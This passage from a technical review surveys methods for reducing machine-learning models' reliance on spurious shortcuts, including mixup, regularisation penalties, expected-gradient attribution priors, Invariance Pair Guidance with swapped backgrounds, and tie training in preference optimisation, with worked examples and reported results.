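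Mixup reduced the damage from the watermark here, the opposite of its effect with the planted pixels. But it did not much reduce the model's tendency to recognise a carton by its watermark. The validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the difference between +40 and +38 is a single picture. Part of mixup's benefit may be that a network trained on superimposed pictures copes better with superimposed text. The watermark is also missing from many carton pictures, whereas the planted pixel matched the label every time.

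In the last row, the model relies less on one shortcut but more on another. Training on pictures with altered textures is meant to stop a model from relying on texture, but it also increased the gain in accuracy on cartons from 40 to 52 points, so the model relied more on the watermark.

Li and colleagues also built a dataset, UrbanCars, to study this under controlled conditions. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two vary independently, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the pictures. Many methods that reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts increased reliance on the other.

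Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out why in a linear model. Each feature has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it matches the label in training. A feature that points to the correct label adds its weight to the score, and one that points to the wrong label subtracts it. The prediction is correct if the total is positive. In UrbanCars, each shortcut has a weight of log 19 = 2.94. Suppose the car itself identifies its type 90% of the time in training, for a weight of log 9 = 2.20. For pictures in which the car points to the correct type, the totals are:

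| Test pictures | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Unusual object only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background and object | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the model misclassify cars on unusual backgrounds, because the object had been cancelling out the misleading background. The model's weight on the background hasn't changed. The lowest total rises from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proved that removing another shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy in this model.

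Alavi's result assumes that the features are independent given the label and that editing the training data completely removes a shortcut. In simulations that met these conditions, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. When half the training inputs were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so a milder correction may cause less of this harm.

Shortcuts can also compete during training. *MiMu* (2025) planted backgrounds and watermarks in a subset of ImageNet and found that models relied more on the background than on the watermark. When both shortcuts were present, performance was between the results for each one alone, which suggests that the watermark had displaced some of the reliance on the background.

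### Penalties that suppress causal features

Weight decay did well in Chidambaram and Ge's tests because the useful feature was stronger than the spurious one. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines the case where useful and spurious features are correlated and the model's designer cannot tell them apart. It divides the inputs of a linear model into known causes of the outcome, unknown causes, and shortcuts, and penalises the weights on the last two.

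One of their penalties is the L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights used in weight decay. It can increase a shortcut's weight, although they state that it can only reduce it. Suppose the outcome equals an unknown cause U, and a shortcut S has a correlation of 0.8 with U. Both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, regression on unlimited data gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0. With squared error and an L2 penalty of strength 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24. The penalty moves weight from the cause to the shortcut because spreading weight over two similar features makes the sum of squares smaller.

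The same problem appeared in their own experiments. On artificial data, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. When it was correlated with unknown causes, the L2 penalty and two others made the model depend on it more. The L1 penalty, which adds up absolute weights and favours models with few features, moved the weight from two causes to a single shortcut that could replace both.

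Only a penalty based on each feature's estimated causal effect succeeded in this test. Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, so they had essentially specified which feature the model should ignore. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes.

On real data, penalties removed reliance on a colour shortcut planted in images of digits, but the results on MultiNLI were worse. Negation words were the shortcut there, and penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on them also made the predictions worse.

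### Label mixing and path penalties

None of these studies tested an explicit path penalty. The minimum-variance theorem concerns training on blended or smoothed labels, so it applies directly to plain mixup but not to Fair Mixup, which gives its blends no labels. The favourable proofs also rely on labelled blends, so they don't support Fair Mixup either.

RNF is a partial exception because it trains the head on softened targets. Like label smoothing, these targets give each blend an optimal output, so they may favour features that are nearly constant within a label. RNF's mixed pairs protect against favouring the sensitive attribute, but not against favouring a second, unlabelled shortcut such as a watermark.

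The study by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to path penalties because it concerns terms added to the loss. It shows the same weakness seen in Fair Mixup's closed-form solution, where the penalty also suppresses useful features that correlate with the unwanted one. But a path penalty has an advantage over weight decay, because attribute labels determine which groups it compares.

That advantage disappears when the correlation is perfect, as in the planted pixel and tinted digit tests. Every training example with a given label then has the same attribute value, so RNF and the equalized odds version of Fair Mixup cannot form pairs. The demographic parity version can, but the two examples in each pair always differ in label as well as attribute, so in the linear solution this version shrinks the weights on the tint and the bird by the same factor.

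## Tests that isolate the unwanted feature

Two ordinary training pictures differ in much more than the background, so path penalties also suppress legitimate features. To avoid this, some researchers divide the change in output among the input features and penalise only the unwanted feature's share. Others build pairs of pictures that differ only in that feature.

### Expected gradients: one share per feature

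Fair Mixup's slope is a sum with one product for each input feature. In the earlier example with three pixels, the products were −0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, kept such products separate. For an example x and a reference example x′, the share of feature i is

shareᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

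The integral averages the model's sensitivity to feature i along the interpolation path. An older method, integrated gradients, uses the same formula with a single reference. This is often an all-black image, which makes black pixels look unimportant by definition. Erion and colleagues instead averaged the share over references drawn from the training data and called the result expected gradients.

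The shares account for the whole change in output. By the chain rule, the products at each point on the path add up to the rate at which the output changes there, so

Σ shareᵢ(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose a bird classifier uses visible feet (x₁) and a land background (a) as follows:

f = 0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.1a + 0.2x₁a

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t. The sensitivity to the feet is 0.4 + 0.2t, which averages 0.5, and the sensitivity to the background is 0.1 + 0.2t, which averages 0.2. These averages are the features' shares of the total change in output, 0.7, as it rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Penalising only the background's share would act on 0.2 of that change instead of all 0.7.

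This also corrects the ranking of the three models in the earlier four-point example. Averaged over all four references, the background's share has an absolute value of 0.30 for the model that uses only the background, 0.15 for the model that combines background and feet, and zero for the harmless model. Neither Fair Mixup nor RNF separated the harmless model from the other two as clearly.

Computing the integral accurately can take hundreds of gradient evaluations per example. Erion and colleagues found that one random reference and one random t were enough in training, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient evaluation to each step.

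### Misleading patches and colours

In their main experiments, Erion and colleagues encouraged models to give similar shares of the attribution to neighbouring pixels, similar shares to related genes, and most of the total to a few medical measurements. None of these experiments involved an unwanted feature. The pixel version more than doubled an image classifier's accuracy under heavy noise but reduced its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 93% to 85%.

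The evidence on spurious features comes from tests of a rival method. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) also penalised the importance of chosen groups of features, but calculated importance differently. According to Erion and colleagues' summary of the comparison, the rival method did better on digits with misleading colours, and expected gradients did better on digits with a misleading grey patch. One plausible reason is that a patch has its own pixels, while colour and shape share the same pixels, so dividing the output among pixels cannot separate colour from shape.

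Rieger and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the cancerous ones did. On test pictures without patches, the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random cancerous picture above a random benign one) was 0.87 with standard training and 0.89 with their penalty. An older penalty on the plain gradient reduced it to 0.75, although memory limits had prevented a wide search for good settings.

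They left expected gradients out of this test because they found it too slow. Erion and colleagues later found it faster than the rival method when training the whole network, but they compared only speed and memory on these pictures. How well expected gradients would have suppressed the patches is therefore unknown.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises a model when the evidence for its decision lies mostly outside a region that a person has marked, and reports gains in accuracy.

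### Invariance Pair Guidance: swapping the background

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, built pairs that differ only in the unwanted feature. They used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture follows the correlation. For 124 birds, they made a second picture by pasting the bird onto the other kind of background. Each training step then has two updates:

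1. **Correction.** The last layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight for each class. The program compares these products for the two pictures in a pair and updates the network to bring them closer. A second term keeps pictures with different labels apart, since otherwise the network could treat all pictures alike.
2. **Classification.** The program calculates the gradient of the usual loss and checks how many pairs receive two different predicted classes. If the proportion reaches a threshold τ, it rescales this gradient to a fraction α of the length of the corrective gradient. Otherwise it only caps the length at twice that of the corrective gradient.

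The usual loss therefore cannot outweigh the correction while too many pairs disagree. Surner and colleagues proved that the corrective loss then falls at every step if the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
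| Standard training | 37.9 | 47.8 |
| Usual loss and pair penalty without rescaling | 33.1 | 72.2 |
| Correction at full strength throughout | 86.1 | 70.9 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 86.3 | 74.7 |

On Waterbirds-100, penalties on evidence outside a box around the bird reached at most 56.1%. The method reached 83.9% with only 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. It also worked when the task was to recognise the background and ignore the bird.

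The second row is relevant to Fair Mixup and RNF because they also only add a penalty to the loss. The penalty failed here even with well-matched pairs. However, this variant seems to have had a fixed penalty weight and no term to keep the classes apart, so a heavier or better-designed penalty might have worked.

The pairs also add new data, because they include waterbirds pasted onto land, which Waterbirds-100 lacks. Ordinary Waterbirds has 56 such pictures, and Yao and colleagues reached 88.0% on it by giving small groups more weight. The set-ups differ, but this result suggests a control in which the 124 new pictures are added to the training set with their labels and given extra weight. The main comparisons by Surner and colleagues do not include this control.

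### Imperfect pairs on CelebA

Gender can't be changed by cutting and pasting part of a photo, so for CelebA, Surner and colleagues prompted an image generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, to change the person's gender while preserving identity and hair colour. Training with 1,208 pairs of original and edited images raised worst-group accuracy by 26.9 percentage points over standard training, but average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% for GroupDRO, which needs a gender label for every training example, and 81.1% for JTT, which doesn't use those labels in training.

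Surner and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the image pairs. Editing a photograph to change the person's gender often changes the hairstyle too, and the generator leaves traces absent from the original. Training the model to treat the two pictures alike can therefore suppress features that help to identify hair colour.

Results on CelebA varied by eight or nine points between runs, so the advantage over constant correction may be due to chance. On Waterbirds-100, the two methods performed almost equally. Most of the benefit there seems to come from limiting the usual gradient, whether or not the limit adapts to the pairs.

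### Tie training: indifference between equally good options

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loss

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better response and away from the worse one. If better responses tend to be longer, favouring longer responses reduces the loss.

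Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proposed adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The program picks the "better" one at random. Over both possible labels, the average loss is

½ · [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)]

The average loss on a tied pair is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2 or m = −2, so the model minimises it by favouring neither response. Ties therefore penalise any difference in how the model scores the two responses, without changing the loss function. But a margin of zero only restores the starting model's preference, so if that model already favoured long answers, ties would not remove the bias.

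Moya and colleagues proved that, in a model that adds up weighted features and has small margins, a spurious feature can gain weight because it is more common in the better responses or because it varies together with a legitimate feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that cancelling the average difference removes only the first cause.

A small example shows the second. Suppose that in half the training pairs the better hotel has three more stars and a lobby one unit larger, and in the other half it has one more star and a lobby one unit smaller. The average difference in lobby size is zero. But the difference in stars minus the difference in lobby size is 2 in every pair, so it varies less than the difference in stars alone. In the quadratic approximation used for the proof, the best weights on stars and lobby size are therefore equal and opposite, and the model scores a hotel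 lower for having a larger lobby. More data of the same kind would not change this. If half of all pairs are ties whose lobbies differ by one unit, the lobby's weight shrinks to 44% of its former size and the stars' weight only to 89%.

### The hotel experiment

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined quality. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant but correlated with quality in training. The ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

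| Correlation in the test data | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary pairs and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25 | 92.40 |
| Removed | 74.00 | 82.85 |
| Reversed | 64.20 | 86.70 |

Ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The extra training pairs alone probably don't explain this. When the researchers added the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant details, accuracy on the reversed test was 77%, ten points lower. Oddly, the model with ties did better on the reversed test than on the one without a correlation. A model that still relied on the irrelevant details should do worst when the correlation is reversed, so the two tests may differ in difficulty for some other reason.

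Each tie in this experiment paired two different hotels. In October 2026, an overlapping team built cleaner ties by copying the better hotel's profile and replacing only its irrelevant details with those of another hotel. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, also selected which ties to use. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two options, so they chose the ties on which a model trained without ties had the largest margins. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for chosen ties and 74.6% for random ones. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses when the number of emojis was misleading, and accuracy was 68.4% for chosen ties and 59.3% for random ones.

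Both teams acknowledge these limits. The experiments use invented or partly controlled data so the researchers know which features are spurious, and neither paper solves the problem of building reliable ties for real preference data. The language model is also tiny by 2026 standards.

### Endpoints or paths?

Invariance Pair Guidance and tie training compare a model's behaviour on the two inputs in a pair. They don't blend the inputs or control the model's behaviour between them.

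With ordinary pairs, group averages can agree at both ends by accident, which was one reason to follow the path between them. Such agreement is less likely with matched pairs, because each pair gives a separate comparison. In the four-point model that combines feet and background, for example, every matched pair would reveal the dependence on the background without any blending.

Penalising output change along the path between paired images could still help when pairs are scarce. A large network could memorise 124 pairs and still use the background to classify other birds. Blends of the paired images would give the network more varied comparisons, though not realistic ones.

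The products that Surner and colleagues compare are proportional to the features entering the last layer. If we blended those features, the path would be straight and a path penalty would add nothing, so the blending would also have to happen earlier in the network. For text, it would have to use internal representations, as InterpoLL does.

No study seems to have compared endpoint and path penalties on the same matched pairs. The experiments with invariance pairs and ties did not include a path penalty. The nearest evidence is Chuang and Mroueh's comparison of Fair Mixup with a gap penalty, but that used ordinary pairs and group averages. A direct test could train three networks using the 124 swapped birds. One would penalise the difference in output between the endpoints, another would penalise the change along the path, and the third would simply train on the new pictures with their labels.

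### The cost of isolating a feature

All these methods need information that ordinary training data lacks. To penalise the coloured patches, Rieger and colleagues first had to find them, so they flagged regions whose colour differed from typical white skin. That rule would need changing for patients with darker skin. Some of the datasets in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) already include such information, for example masks that separate plant leaves from their background.

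Anyone who can locate or change the unwanted feature may have a simpler remedy. When Rieger and colleagues left out the training pictures with patches, the AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for their penalty. Surner and colleagues tested their method on coloured digits whose colours were misleading in the test data. It reached 72.8% accuracy, up from 16.1% with standard training, but standard training on greyscale digits reached 73.1%. A penalty is more useful when the feature can't be deleted, or when deleting it would destroy useful information.

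Some features cannot be changed alone, even in principle. In a census record, changing "male" to "female" leaves "husband" in place, and if that is changed too, it is unclear which occupation or working hours should go with it. Expected gradients has the same difficulty, because it can attribute none of the output to the gender column even when the model infers gender from the other columns.

Ties require less knowledge, since someone only has to judge that two responses are equally good. Training on a tie can then reduce the weight of any spurious feature that differs between the responses, even if nobody has named it. But the judgement can be biased. A judge who overrates long answers may rate a short, good response and a long, slightly worse one as equal. To score them equally, the model has to reward length enough to offset the lower quality, so training on such ties preserves part of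 the bias.
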